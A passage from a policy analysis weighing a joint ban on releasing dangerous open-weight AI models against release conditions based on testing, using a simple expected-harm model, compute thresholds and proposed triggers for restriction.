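The last row of the table is the best argument for a full restriction. CNAS warns that some judgments may be wrong without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model that clears "a badly drawn line" spreads around the world. A single mistake is enough to release a dangerous model that anyone can download.

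Nobody knows what share of dangerous models the tests would catch. Suppose developers in A and B finish five such models in a year, and the tests catch each one with a probability of 90 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is released is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With tests that catch 99 percent, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The errors may well be correlated, since institutes that use similar methods will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, where the 90 percent tests catch either all five models or none, the chance of a release is 10 percent.

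Under a full restriction, a model in the barred class stays private whether or not testers find a danger, so the rule also covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It is easier to verify as well, because each government can see whether the other's developers have published a barred model and doesn't have to trust a foreign test report.

Officials can still define the restricted class badly. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would miss gpt-oss-120b, and it would miss increasingly capable models each year as training became more efficient. NTIA gave an older example of the same problem. People were making sexual abuse images with models well below ten billion parameters, the minimum size at which US policy then treated a model as a potential security risk. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but also keep many more harmless ones private.

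A joint ban is better than joint conditions when q × X is greater than V. Here q is the chance that conditions let at least one dangerous model through in a year, X is the harm that such a release would cause, and V is the value of the harmless models that a ban would keep private.

If V is $50 billion, an invented figure, a ban is worthwhile once X exceeds about $122 billion when the tests have a q of 41 percent, or $1 trillion when they have a q of 5 percent. Greenblatt estimated the yearly damage from open models that help amateurs make biological weapons at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Someone who accepts that estimate could reasonably favour a ban with the weaker tests and oppose one with the stronger tests. Better testing therefore weakens the case for a ban even if the models become no safer.

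### What should move a government to restrict

The US government never published thresholds for the monitoring that NTIA recommended in 2024, but the three quantities suggest what to watch.

To estimate q, a government needs to know how often models that passed its tests turn out to be dangerous. Outside teams could keep attacking published models, with no more money than the original testers assumed an attacker would have. If one model exceeded the ceiling, the government could widen its safety margin. If several models from different developers did, the tests would be missing the dangers they were designed to catch, and the government should stop relying on them to approve releases.

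A full restriction would add much more if an uplift trial showed that novices with an open model could do harmless versions of the hardest laboratory steps about as well as trained biologists. The threshold for a restriction should be lower for biology than for hacking because biological defences take longer to build. Open models may match closed ones within months, so a legislature would need to pass the power to restrict them in advance and specify the test result that activates it.

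V could shrink without a deliberate decision. If nearly all new open models in a class exceed the ceiling, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning still remove their safeguards, conditions will already block most of them. A full restriction on that class would then sacrifice little more and would remove the risk of passing a model by mistake.

A serious attack with an open model would create strong political pressure for a ban, but a ban wouldn't take the model away from the attackers. Before restricting future open models, a government should find out whether the one used in the attack had passed its tests and whether a more capable model would have made the attack much worse. If a gang had used an old model against a hospital that hadn't installed a year-old patch, a ban on new weights would be a poor response.

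Even strong evidence on all of this wouldn't justify a ban by a country that trails in open models, because its ban would give defenders no extra time. That country's trigger for a ban should include a commitment from the leading country to restrict as well. The leading country could reasonably restrict releases alone for a few weeks if defenders needed that time, for example to distribute a patch for a flaw that its next open model can exploit. Any restriction should expire after a fixed period unless the government renews it, since better tests or faster vaccine production could make it unnecessary.
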